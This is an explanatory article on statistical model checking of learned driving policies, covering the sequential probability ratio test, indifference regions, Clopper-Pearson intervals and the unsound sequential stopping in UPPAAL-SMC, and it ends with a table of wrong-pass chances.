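# Statistical model checking of learned driving policies without a formal system model

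## What does statistical model checking establish about a driving policy?

Statistical model checking is a way to judge how often a system breaks a stated requirement. An engineer runs the system many times under randomly drawn conditions, records whether each run met the requirement, and uses the number of failures to perform a hypothesis test or compute a confidence interval. The technique comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that hardware and software behave as specified. It is used there for systems too large or too irregular to analyse exactly, such as a car steered by a neural network using camera images.

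Suppose a company has trained a driving policy, a program whose decisions come from a neural network, and an independent assessor wants to certify that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. The assessor has a simulator, recorded sensor data and a limited budget. Whether the assessor can justify this claim depends on the number of failures, how the assessor produced the runs, and which population of drives the "1 in 1,000" refers to.

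### Computing a probability and sampling it

The older technique, probabilistic model checking, computes the probability of failure instead of estimating it. It requires a formal system model, a mathematical description that fixes the probability of every behaviour. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the technique's first algorithms to the 1980s.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) illustrate such a model with a cooperative children's board game in which players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The user of their program, Storm, first defines a state by the fruit left on each tree, the position of the raven and the result of the last roll. The user then lists the actions available in each state and the probability of each state that can follow. From this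 description, Storm generates every reachable state and solves a system of equations for the probability of winning. The result is exact up to numerical precision and does not depend on random sampling. The model has 90 states for a game with two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and a raven two steps away, and about 22,500 for the full game.

Each additional variable multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state space explosion. Regular structure makes large models easier to handle. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than 10 billion states each, but city traffic lacks that regularity.

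Statistical model checking avoids enumerating a system's states. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes how the checker generates random runs one at a time, scores each and discards it, so memory use stays constant however many states the system has. The number of runs depends on the precision and confidence the user wants, not on the size of the system. In tool competitions that accept approximate answers, sampling tools can easily beat exhaustive ones.

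In exchange, the user gives up certainty and the ability to leave nondeterminism unresolved. Nondeterminism is a choice in the system to which nobody has assigned a probability. An exhaustive checker can handle it by computing the worst case over all the ways of making the choice, but a sampler has to make the choice somehow to produce a run. If the model leaves open whether an oncoming driver yields, exhaustive checking can cover both possibilities, while a simulation needs a rule or a frequency for yielding, and its result holds for that rule or frequency.

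### Why a camera-driven policy lacks a formal model

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs that formal verification needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. For a car, the two models are difficult to write, but the property is easy. For example, "keep a minimum distance from every object" is precise and doesn't mention neural networks.

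*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) models the vehicle as a loop of four functions. At each time step, a sensor turns the true state, together with conditions such as light and weather, into an observation. The perception stack, the neural networks that interpret the sensor data, turns the observation into an estimate of the state. A control policy chooses an action from the estimate, and the laws of motion produce the next state. The paper treats the control policy and the laws of motion as known, sensing and perception as black boxes, and the distribution of the conditions as unknown.

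An exhaustive checker would need, for example, the probability that the network overlooks a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The network's output for any given image can be calculated from its weights, but nobody knows how probable each image is. A colour camera with one million pixels and 256 brightness levels per channel can in principle produce so many different images that writing down their number takes more than seven million digits. The bigger problem is that few of these images make sense and, as *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception systems through simulators, points out, one cannot describe which ones do. The environment outside the camera is hardly better defined. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic, let alone model how they behave.

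The design of current networks also makes verification harder. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) finds that many verification tools accept only simple feedforward networks of shallow or moderate depth, whereas leading robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. The newest driving policies map raw sensor streams directly to driving actions, according to *X-World* (GWM Team at XPeng, 2026). Such a policy need not produce an explicit estimate of its surroundings, and without one there is no natural point at which to break the control loop and replace the camera with a simpler model.

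Exhaustive checking may still be possible. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, call it an open question how to build a provably conservative model of a camera and network. For an automatic braking system, they offer a method for building a model that is conservative with high probability. However, they fit that model to labelled perception data, so the exact computation rests on an earlier statistical estimate from samples.

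In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons (2002) called their procedure "model independent" and required only a way to generate sample execution paths, which are records of the states a system passes through and the time it spends in each. Their 2006 paper, *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, again combined hypothesis testing with simulation, arguing that numerical techniques scale poorly as a model grows and work only for restricted classes of system. Most later tools, however, assume, as Budde and colleagues do, that the user supplies a model in a formal modelling language, from which the tool draws runs.

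Younes and Simmons still require a probability measure over the paths, since without one "the probability that a path satisfies the property" has no meaning. They called this "not a serious restriction" for the models they had in mind, because those models supplied the measure. Without a formal model, whoever sets up the runs has to supply it.

### Runs, outcomes and the failure probability

A run is one simulated or real drive of bounded length, which the assessor judges at its end as failed or not failed. "No collision within 60 seconds" is a time-bounded safety property, so a run can end as failed as soon as the car crashes, or as not failed after 60 seconds without a crash. "The car never collides" has no time limit, so no finite drive can confirm it. Younes and Simmons restricted their logic to time-bounded properties to limit how long each simulation has to last.

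Each run yields a number X that is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the chance that X equals 1 for a run drawn at random from a stated distribution. If k of n runs fail, the natural estimate of p is k/n. This calculation does not use anything else that happened during a run, such as a near miss.

The hourly failure rate allowed by the example's threshold depends on the length of each run. One failure in 1,000 runs of 60 seconds is one failure in under 17 hours of driving, which would be a very poor record for a car on the road. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold for aircraft of one failure in a billion flight hours, which is about 60 million times stricter. The example uses 1 in 1,000 to keep the numbers small. The same logic applies to stricter thresholds, but they require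 more runs.

The failure probability p depends on both the policy and the distribution of runs. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) tests a ready-made neural driving policy in the simulator MetaDrive, with 1,000 runs for each of seven road layouts. One property forbade the car to stay below a set low speed for more than three consecutive time steps. The car satisfied it in 98% of runs on a straight road followed by a random choice of curve, intersection or roundabout, but in 38% of runs on a sequence of curve, intersection, straight, intersection and curve. The failure rate for the same policy and property was therefore 2% on one layout and 62% on the other. The policy had not been trained to satisfy this property, so these figures are not a measure of its quality. A failure rate is close to meaningless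 without a description of the sampling distribution, which is the distribution from which the tester actually drew the runs.

The standard formulas also assume that the runs are independent and identically distributed. Runs are identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution, so the tester cannot update the policy or switch to easier roads partway through. They are independent if the outcome of one run does not change the probabilities for the next. Sixty consecutive minutes from one afternoon's drive are not independent, because they share the same weather, traffic and dirt on the lens. If low sun blinds the camera in one minute, it probably does so in the next, so the 60 results carry less information than 60 independent runs would.

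### Two errors and one percentage

Even with perfect sampling, an unsafe policy can pass by chance. A policy that fails on average once in 500 runs has twice the failure rate the threshold allows, yet it has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. An assessor who passes every policy that does so will pass about one in seven policies with this failure rate.

A hypothesis test limits two kinds of error. The false-alarm probability, alpha, is the chance that the test rejects a policy that is safe enough. The false-pass probability, beta, is the chance that it accepts a policy that is too dangerous. The user sets limits on both in advance. The user also picks an indifference region, a range of failure probabilities around the threshold where these limits don't apply, because no finite number of runs can reliably separate a policy just below the threshold from one just above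 it. The sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and Simmons adopted, uses both error limits and an indifference region.

Both probabilities are probabilities of a verdict given the policy's true state, and it is easy to mistake them for probabilities of the state given the verdict. Younes and Simmons state the two limits correctly but then make this mistake, writing alpha as a bound on the probability that the property holds given that the test has rejected it. The difference can be large. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate policies are safe enough and 980 are too dangerous, and that the test errs 5% of the time in each direction. On average it passes 19 of the safe policies and 49 of the dangerous ones. About 72% of the passed policies are then dangerous, even though the false-pass probability is 5%, because the share also depends on how many of the candidates were dangerous.

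Readers can make the same reversal with confidence intervals. Suppose the assessor's report reads "p is below 0.001, with 95% confidence". Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that the percentage describes a long series of intervals, not any single one. If the assessor repeated the assessment many times with fresh runs, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be correct. This long-run share is called the procedure's coverage. The figure does not mean that this policy has a 95% chance of meeting the threshold, or that 95% of runs are safe. Bayesian statistics can give a direct probability for p, but, as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes, only with further assumptions about which values were plausible to begin with.

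According to Greenland and colleagues, the 95% coverage holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, including those about how the data were produced. This condition matters more here than in most applications. The 95% figure does not account for the chance that an assumption is wrong.

### From a count of failures to the road

An assessor who approves the policy for road use based on simulated runs makes three inferences, and the stated confidence applies to only one of them.

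If the runs are independent and the procedure is sound, mathematics alone justifies the inference from the observed runs to the sampling distribution, regardless of how the policy works internally. A procedure is sound if its real error rate never exceeds the stated rate. But in practice the inference can still go wrong. Budde and colleagues surveyed the available tools and found that many use approximate intervals that miss the true value more often than the stated error rate, even when the user has a complete formal model.

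The next inference is from the sampling distribution to the population of sensor inputs. If the company recorded 5,000 scenes, or starting situations, and the simulator picks one at random for each run, a million runs will determine the failure probability over those scenes very accurately. But they provide little information about scenes the cars did not record, and more runs from the same collection do not help. This gap is serious for a neural perception stack. Peper and colleagues describe such systems as fragile when the visual distribution shifts, and they found no earlier work on formal models of perception that examined what happens to the guarantee under such a shift.

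A policy's failure rate in simulation may differ from its failure rate on the road. He et al. define the true failure rate as an average over the scenarios that the real vehicle and environment generate, whereas a simulation generates scenarios from estimates of both. Rendered rain may be easier to see through than real rain, and simulated drivers may brake more predictably than people do. With such differences, more simulation runs narrow the interval around the wrong value, and He et al. warn that this value may underestimate the true failure rate. Testing on real roads avoids this problem, but it is expensive and slow and puts other people at risk. The industry still relies heavily on road tests, though the XPeng team adds that they cover a limited range of situations and are hard to reproduce.

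## How does the sequential probability ratio test decide whether a policy is safe enough?

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two candidate failure probabilities after every run and stops once the results fit one of them much better than the other. Wald introduced the test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), and Younes and Simmons brought it into statistical model checking in 2002. An assessor who fixes the number of runs in advance has to complete all of them, even if the first thousand are conclusive, whereas the SPRT stops early when a policy is very good or very bad.

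### The likelihood ratio and its thresholds

The assessor first chooses two failure probabilities: p0, at which a policy is safe enough to pass, and a higher one, p1, at which it is too dangerous to pass. In the running example, p1 is the limit the assessor has to enforce, 0.001, and p0 is half that, 0.0005.

Suppose that n runs have produced k failures. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of that exact sequence of results is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Dividing its value at p1 by its value at p0 gives the likelihood ratio:

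R = (p1/p0)^k × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n − k)

R starts at 1. In the example, each failure doubles it and each clean run lowers it by about 0.05%, so a failure is much stronger evidence of danger than a clean run is of safety. After each run, the assessor rejects the policy if R has reached an upper threshold A, passes it if R has fallen to a lower threshold B, and otherwise simulates another run.

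Wald's thresholds are A = (1 − beta)/alpha and B = beta/(1 − alpha), where alpha is the false-alarm probability and beta the false-pass probability. The test rejects a policy only when R reaches A, so each sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least A times as probable under p1 as under p0. Summing over these sequences shows that the total probability of rejection is also at least A times as high under p1 as under p0. The assessor wants these totals to be 1 − beta and alpha respectively, so A cannot exceed (1 − beta)/alpha. The same reasoning for sequences that end in a pass shows that B cannot be lower than beta/(1 − alpha). Wald set both thresholds at these limits.

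The 2002 paper by Younes and Simmons prints the test's two stopping conditions the wrong way round. A high ratio is evidence that the system does not meet its requirement, but anyone who programs the test as printed will accept that the system meets it when the ratio is high.

### How many runs the example needs

With both error limits at 5%, A is 19 and B is 1/19. If no run fails, R falls to 1/19 after 5,885 runs and the policy passes. Each failure doubles R, and it takes about 1,385 more clean runs to undo that. A rejection takes at least five failures, because R is only 16 even if the first four runs all fail.

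| Failures so far | The policy passes when the total number of runs reaches | The assessor rejects if the latest failure came no later than run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,885 | – |
| 1 | 7,271 | – |
| 5 | 12,816 | 1,046 |
| 10 | 19,748 | 7,978 |
| 15 | 26,679 | 14,909 |

The average length of the test depends on how safe the policy is. Each clean run changes ln R by one fixed amount, and each failure changes it by another. Wald's approximation gives the expected number of runs as the expected final value of ln R divided by its average change per run. At p0, ln R ends near −2.94 in 95% of tests and near +2.94 in the other 5%, an average of −2.65. The average change per run is −0.000154, so the test takes about 17,300 runs. At p1, the average change is +0.000193, and the same calculation gives about 13,700 runs.

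Both figures are slightly too low, because the last failure before a rejection usually carries R past 19 instead of exactly to it. Correcting for this raises them to about 17,600 and 14,900. Policies whose failure rates are far from the two tested values need fewer runs. On average, it takes about 6,800 runs to pass a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs, and about 500 to reject one that fails once in 100.

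A fixed-size test with the same two error limits needs about 31,500 runs regardless of the policy. The SPRT roughly halves that on average. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) restates the classical result by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that any test whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of a given SPRT needs at least as many runs on average, both at p0 and at p1. These are averages, so an individual SPRT can still need more runs than the fixed-size test.

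An assessor who cares only about false passes could use a much shorter test that requires 2,995 runs without a failure, about half of what the SPRT requires. A policy that fails with probability 0.001 per run has just under a 5% chance of passing this test. But a policy at p0, twice as safe as required, would fail the test 78% of the time.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, make a similar comparison for road tests of driver-assistance systems, measured in distance driven. They calculate that the distance the SPRT requires at the first failure is shorter than that of a zero-failure test with a 1% false-pass limit only if the designer tolerates a false-alarm probability of about 92%. They see the ability to continue testing after a failure as the SPRT's main advantage. Extending a fixed-size test after a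 disappointing result gives a dangerous system another chance to pass by luck, so the stated error limit no longer holds. The SPRT avoids this problem because its error limits already account for a check after every run.

### The indifference region

The test needs a gap between p0 and p1. If the two were equal, R would stay at 1 forever. Any test with a maximum length also needs a gap, because its probability of passing a policy is a polynomial in p and so changes smoothly. That probability cannot drop from 95% for policies just below 0.001 to 5% for policies just above. Between the values of p where it is 95% and 5%, there must be some where the test passes a policy about half the time.

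The test needs more runs when p0 and p1 are closer together. Raising p0 to 0.0009 while leaving p1 at 0.001 increases the average number of runs for a policy with failure probability p0 from 17,300 to about 510,000. The expected number of failures in 100,000 runs is then 90 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other, a difference that chance can easily produce.

If the true failure probability lies inside the indifference region, the assessor still gets a verdict, but neither error limit applies to it. In the example, the chance of passing falls from about 95% at a failure probability of 0.0005 to 5% at 0.001, and is close to even at 0.00072. Tests are longest near that midpoint, averaging about 25,000 runs by Wald's approximation. A policy with p = 0.0009 meets the requirement of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs, yet it passes only about one time in eight. The developer therefore needs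 a failure probability well below the limit to be reasonably sure of passing.

Where the assessor places the indifference region matters more for safety than how wide it is. Younes and Simmons centred it on the threshold, with an equal margin on each side. In the example, a margin of 0.0005 gives p0 = 0.0005 and p1 = 0.0015. The 5% false-pass limit then covers only policies that fail at least 1.5 times as often as allowed. A policy with p = 0.0012, which exceeds the permitted rate by a fifth, would pass about 18% of the time. This may be harmless for a requirement on computer network delays, but a safety case is a claim that the policy's failure rate does not exceed the permitted rate.

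A safety assessor should therefore set p1, not the midpoint, at the lowest unacceptable failure probability. Reliability engineers define their guarantee at the same end of the region. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a guide from the British safety and reliability society SaRS, defines the consumer's risk as the probability of accepting equipment whose true mean time between failures is below the lower of the two test values the planner chose.

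Betschinske and colleagues state that, for driving systems, both tested values must be at least as strict as the acceptable limit. They found that an earlier proposal for applying the SPRT to driver assistance broke this rule by using the acceptable limit as the good value and a worse failure rate as the bad one. Its test needed less driving than their baseline, but only because it distinguished barely acceptable systems from clearly worse ones. Systems slightly worse than acceptable could pass more often than the stated error limit.

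When p1 is set at the limit, every policy in the indifference region is acceptable, so the only possible error there is to reject one, which hurts the developer. The assessor can then choose p0 to fit the testing budget. A lower p0 shortens the test but rejects more policies that meet the requirement.

### The actual error probabilities

Wald derived his thresholds by assuming that R always stops exactly on one of them. Because R can overshoot, the true error probabilities differ from alpha and beta. According to Fischer and Ramdas, Wald's thresholds guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most alpha/(1 − beta) and a false-pass probability of at most beta/(1 − alpha). They also guarantee that the two probabilities sum to at most alpha + beta, so one can exceed its limit, but not both.

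In the example, each error probability is at most 5.26%. R overshoots almost entirely on the failing side, because a clean run changes R so little that a passing policy stops practically on B, whereas a single failure can take R from 18 to 36. A calculation that treats failures as a Poisson process, which is very accurate for such small probabilities, gives a true false-alarm probability of about 4.0% and a true false-pass probability of about 5.05%. The false-pass probability, which is the one that matters for safety, is therefore slightly above the intended 5%. The bound also loosens quickly if the assessor accepts more false alarms. With alpha at 50% and beta at 5%, it allows a false-pass probability of up to 10%.

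Many users do not know that Wald's thresholds are approximate. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) still describes them as keeping both errors below their limits, while Younes and Simmons mention a "slight approximation" in a footnote. Fischer and Ramdas name two R packages that apply the approximate thresholds.

The assessor can obtain strict limits by setting A = 1/alpha and B = beta, which are 20 and 1/20 in the example. The false-pass limit is then mathematically guaranteed, and the number of clean runs needed for a pass rises by less than 2%, from 5,885 to 5,987.

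The proof relies on an inequality published by Jean Ville in 1939. Suppose the policy really fails with probability p1, and consider the inverse ratio M = 1/R, which measures the evidence that the policy is safe. A failure multiplies M by p0/p1, and a clean run multiplies it by (1 − p0)/(1 − p1). The expected value of the next factor is

p1 × (p0/p1) + (1 − p1) × (1 − p0)/(1 − p1) = p0 + (1 − p0) = 1.

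On average, then, M neither grows nor shrinks. Such a process is a martingale, and it behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. If a martingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the probability that it ever reaches a value x is at most 1/x. This result is Ville's inequality. In Ramdas's proof, in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, the gambler stops on first reaching x. Stopping cannot raise the expected amount of money above the initial 1. A gambler who has reached x holds at least x, so x times the probability of reaching it is at most 1.

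A policy passes when R falls to beta, which is when M reaches 1/beta. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most beta, however long the test runs. The same argument with p0 and p1 swapped shows that setting A = 1/alpha keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most alpha.

The argument also covers policies with a failure probability above p1. For these policies, the factor below 1 occurs more often and the factor above 1 less often, so M shrinks on average and is even less likely to reach 1/beta. The same limit therefore holds for every policy with p at or above 0.001, and the assessor does not need to know the exact failure probability. Fischer and Ramdas prove a corresponding result for any family of distributions in which higher observed values always favour higher values of the parameter.

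Because the false-pass limit holds at all times, an assessor who runs out of money may abandon the test, as long as the policy then does not pass. Stopping early without a pass can only reduce the number of false passes. But the limit applies only to a single test of a single policy, and a developer whose policy does not pass will usually retrain it and submit a new version. If a company submits ten versions, each with a failure probability of 0.001 and a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

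The strict thresholds leave a little of the permitted error unused because of overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas recover some of it with a method called boosting. At each step, they multiply the evidence by the largest factor that keeps its expected value at most 1, counting any value above the threshold as equal to the threshold. In their simulations of normally distributed data, a one-sided test with boosting needed 3.4% to 11.8% fewer observations. Boosting would do little to help an assessor reach a pass sooner, because R hardly overshoots the threshold for a pass.

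### Wrong answers, missing answers and long tests

Every test has some weakness when p is close to the threshold, and Reijsbergen and colleagues classify tests by that weakness. The SPRT and fixed-size tests that always decide whether p is above or below the threshold belong to the class that may give a wrong answer more often than the stated limit. Users of these tests specify how close p must be to the threshold for wrong answers to be tolerable. UPPAAL, one of the model checkers they examined, used the SPRT for yes-or-no questions.

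Another class of tests sometimes gives no verdict instead of a wrong one. The user computes a confidence interval for p and reaches a verdict only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. The user also specifies how close p must be to the threshold for a missing verdict to be acceptable. A modified SPRT can also end without a conclusion. The user runs two SPRTs on the same results, one with its indifference region just above the threshold and one with it just below.

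Tests in the remaining class reach a verdict for every p except the threshold itself and always keep to the error limit, but they need extremely many simulation runs when p is close to the threshold. They track the difference between the number of failures and the number expected at the threshold. Chance alone makes this difference grow roughly with the square root of the number of runs, whereas a p that differs from the threshold makes it grow in proportion to the number of runs. The stopping boundary therefore has to grow faster than the square root, or the difference will eventually cross it by chance. It also has to grow more slowly than the number of runs, or the difference may never reach it when p is only slightly above or below the threshold. Reijsbergen and colleagues present two such tests, which they call the Azuma and Darling tests, and knew of no model checker that had implemented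 either.

With such a test, the assessor would not have to choose p0, but testing a policy with p = 0.00099 could then use up almost any budget. The SPRT with p1 at the limit seems better for a safety assessment because its wrong answers near the limit are rejections of acceptable policies, and the bound on the probability of passing a dangerous policy still holds.

### What the proof assumes about the policy

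R is calculated from the number of runs, the number of failures and the two tested probabilities. The proof adds a condition on how likely the next run is to fail. Neither uses the policy's architecture, training or network size, or the number of states the car can be in. The test therefore works the same way for a transformer that reads camera images as for a weighted coin, if both fail with the same probability in independent runs.

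Reijsbergen and colleagues allow the system to be a black box, meaning the tester knows nothing about its internal workings. They require only a well-defined probability measure over the runs, a verdict on each run in finite time, and a rule for resolving any nondeterminism. A simulator can in principle meet these conditions without a formal system model.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) uses a sequential test to compare the unknown success rates of two learned robot policies, and the number of trials adapts to the difficulty of the comparison. The null hypothesis covers every pair of success rates in which the new policy is no better than the old one, and the test's error limit has to hold for the pair that is hardest to tell apart. The test needs no model of the robot's sensors or body, although both affect the outcome of each trial.

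Using the system's structure to reduce the number of runs requires assumptions about the system. Pomalapally and colleagues, who also treat their driving policy as a black box, estimate its performance on a long route from separate simulations of the route's parts. To join the parts, they assume that the policy's action depends only on the current state, so applying the method to a policy that remembers earlier camera frames would need separate justification. They also assume that the states in which the car leaves one part overlap with those in which it enters the next. For one combination of route and requirement, the estimate differed from direct simulation by almost 12 percentage points, which they attribute to a mismatch between these states. Counting failures over complete runs requires neither assumption.

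However, the proof requires a policy at or above p1 to fail the next run with probability at least p1 whatever happened in earlier runs, and this condition is easy to violate. For example, a policy might fail in every run when fog and low sun coincide, which happens on one afternoon in 1,000, and never fail otherwise. Its failure probability is then 0.001. With the strict thresholds, an assessor who draws a new afternoon for each run will pass this policy at most 5% of the time. If the assessor instead takes all the runs from one randomly chosen afternoon, the policy will pass 99.9% of the time. After the first clean run, the chance of a later failure is zero, but the test still counts every repetition as more evidence of safety.

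## How does the Clopper-Pearson interval work, and does UPPAAL-SMC use it validly?

The SPRT tests whether a policy's failure probability is above or below one threshold. An assessor may also want a range of plausible values for that probability, which a confidence interval provides. The Clopper-Pearson interval, introduced in 1934, uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation. Its coverage guarantee therefore holds for any failure probability and any number of runs, provided that number doesn't depend on the results. UPPAAL-SMC, a statistical model checker from Uppsala and Aalborg universities, meets this condition only if the user sets the number of runs. In its default mode, when sampling stops depends on the results, so the stated confidence is no longer guaranteed.

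### Building the interval from a test

Suppose that 4 of 10,000 runs fail. The assessor can test candidate values of the failure probability p against this result. If p were 0.002, the assessor would expect about 20 failures, and the chance of seeing 4 or fewer would be less than 1 in 50,000. At p = 0.001 the chance is 2.9%, and at p = 0.000915 it is 5%. The assessor rejects every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value, 0.000915, is the one-sided 95% upper limit.

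A two-sided interval also has a lower limit, found by asking how likely 4 or more failures would be. *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (2013) gives the standard construction, which divides the permitted error probability, here called delta, equally between the two sides. For k failures in n runs, the limits are the solutions of two equations:

P(k or more failures, given the lower limit) = delta/2

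P(k or fewer failures, given the upper limit) = delta/2

The interval misses the true p only if one of these two tests rejects it. Each test does so with probability at most delta/2, so the coverage is at least 1 − delta.

In the example, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.00011 to 0.00102, so it includes 0.001, although the one-sided limit lies below 0.001. An assessor who only needs to know that p is not too high can use the one-sided limit, but must choose it before seeing the results.

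A computer finds the limits as quantiles of a beta distribution:

lower limit = B(delta/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = B(1 − delta/2; k + 1, n − k)

B(q; a, b) is the value that a beta-distributed number with parameters a and b falls below with probability q. The lower limit is 0 if no run fails, and the upper limit is 1 if every run fails. The beta distribution arises because we can treat each run as drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and failing if the number is below p. More than k runs fail exactly when the (k + 1)-th smallest of the n numbers is below p, and that number has a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

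The Clopper-Pearson interval usually covers the true value more often than its confidence level requires, because the number of failures is a whole number. Suppose a policy's true failure probability is p = 0.001. With 2,994 runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit always covers p, since even zero failures give a limit just above 0.001. With 2,995 runs, zero failures give a limit just below 0.001, and the coverage drops from 100% to 95.0%.

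Budde and colleagues calculated such coverage exactly for several kinds of interval, using 50 runs and a confidence level of 90%. For each p, they computed the interval for every possible count and added up the probabilities of the counts whose interval contained p. The Clopper-Pearson interval reached 90% coverage for every p. The common textbook interval, which assumes that the estimate is normally distributed, fell short for many values of p. It is especially unsuitable for rare failures because its width is zero when no run fails. A policy with p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, and the textbook interval would then put its failure probability at exactly 0.

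### What a clean record is worth

If no run fails, the upper limit has a simple formula. A policy with failure probability p completes n clean runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires the 2,995 clean runs of the zero-failure test, or about 50 hours of driving if each run lasts 60 seconds. A limit of 1 in a million requires about 3 million clean runs, or about 50,000 hours.

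A single failure raises the number of runs required for a failure-rate bound of 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to 4,742. Each figure is valid only if the assessor chose it beforehand.

### What UPPAAL-SMC does

UPPAAL-SMC simulates networks of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and draws their delays from probability distributions. *Uppaal SMC Tutorial* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates it on a model of trains approaching a single-track bridge. The tool uses the SPRT to compare a probability with a threshold, and returns a Clopper-Pearson interval when the user asks for the probability itself.

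Testing whether a probability exceeds a threshold can take far fewer runs than estimating it. Estimating the probability that a certain train crosses within 100 time units took 383 runs and gave an interval from 0.502 to 0.602. Confirming that the same probability exceeds 0.2 took between 49 and 67 runs in each of five attempts.

According to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries*, the user may specify the number of runs for an estimate. If the user fixes this number in advance, the tool computes one Clopper-Pearson interval at the end, and the result is sound. Another documentation page, *Verifying Requirements*, says the method guarantees minimum coverage, which is correct in this case.

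If the user doesn't specify the number of runs, the tool recomputes the interval after every run and stops when its half-width is down to epsilon. The user sets epsilon and the error probability, delta, which are both 0.05 by default. UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals* compares this method with the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, which fixes the number of runs in advance at ln(2/delta)/(2 × epsilon²). At the default settings, the bound requires 738 runs whatever the true probability is. The sequential method needs at most 411 runs. It needs the most when the probability is close to one half, and can stop after 72 if the event never occurs.

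The figure of 72 comes from the zero-failure formula with delta/2 in place of delta. It is the smallest n for which 1 − 0.025^(1/n) is below 0.05. The 2015 tutorial reports a stop after only 36 runs with identical outcomes, the smallest n for which the same expression is below 0.1. The tool therefore seems to treat one-sided results more strictly than it did then.

For the driving policy, 72 clean runs only put p below about 5%, which is 50 times the permitted rate. A policy that fails in 1 of 100 runs on average has a 48.5% chance of completing all 72 without a failure. The chance is 93% for a policy exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 and 87% for one that fails twice as often, so the default result hardly distinguishes them. By the same formula, reducing epsilon to 0.001 raises the earliest stopping point to 3,688 clean runs. That number is in the right range, but the stopping method has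 a more serious problem.

### Why stopping at a narrow interval is unsound

When the number of runs n is fixed in advance, the interval contains p in at least 95% of cases, averaged over all the results those runs could produce. Stopping when the interval is narrow enough selects some of those results. The Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when the observed share of failures is close to 0 or 1 than when it is near one half. If failures are rare, a stretch with unusually few of them narrows the interval and ends the test, while a stretch with unusually many widens it, and the test continues until further runs correct the estimate. The procedure therefore tends to keep underestimates of p and correct overestimates, which can make a policy look safer than it is.

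Budde and colleagues describe the same problem as a correlation between the sample mean and the width of the interval. To calculate the sequential method's coverage for a half-width of 0.05 and a confidence level of 90%, they listed every combination of successes and runs at which the method would stop, worked out the probability of reaching each, and checked whether the resulting interval contained p. Coverage fell below 90% for some values of p.

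This problem was already known. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (Chen and Chen, 2013) calls it a "fundamental flaw" in an earlier statistical paper to treat the last fixed-size interval as valid after such a stop. *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017) names UPPAAL-SMC as a tool that works this way and notes that the scheme does not guarantee the stated error in general. UPPAAL's documentation page on confidence intervals lists a journal version of Chen and Chen's paper as further reading, yet states that intervals should not miss the true value more often than the chosen error level.

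Other tools have similar defects. The survey by Budde and colleagues covers eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and five of them, including UPPAAL-SMC, use a sound method by default. Ten tools in the survey accept a desired precision instead, but only two of these use a sound method by default. Both rely on the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound (called the Okamoto bound in the survey), so they use far more runs than necessary. The model checker PRISM uses Student's t-distribution, which is unsound for probabilities, in both modes.

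### Waiting for the upper limit to fall below 1 in 1,000

A safety assessor is more likely to wait for a favourable limit than for a narrow interval. Suppose the assessor checks the one-sided 95% limit after every run and passes the policy as soon as the limit drops below 0.001. With no failures, the policy passes at run 2,995. If there has been a failure by then, the earliest it can pass is run 4,742.

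The following table gives the chance that a policy with p = 0.001, which should not pass, has done so by each opportunity.

| Failures so far | Limit falls below 0.001 at run | Chance of a wrong pass by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 10.8% |

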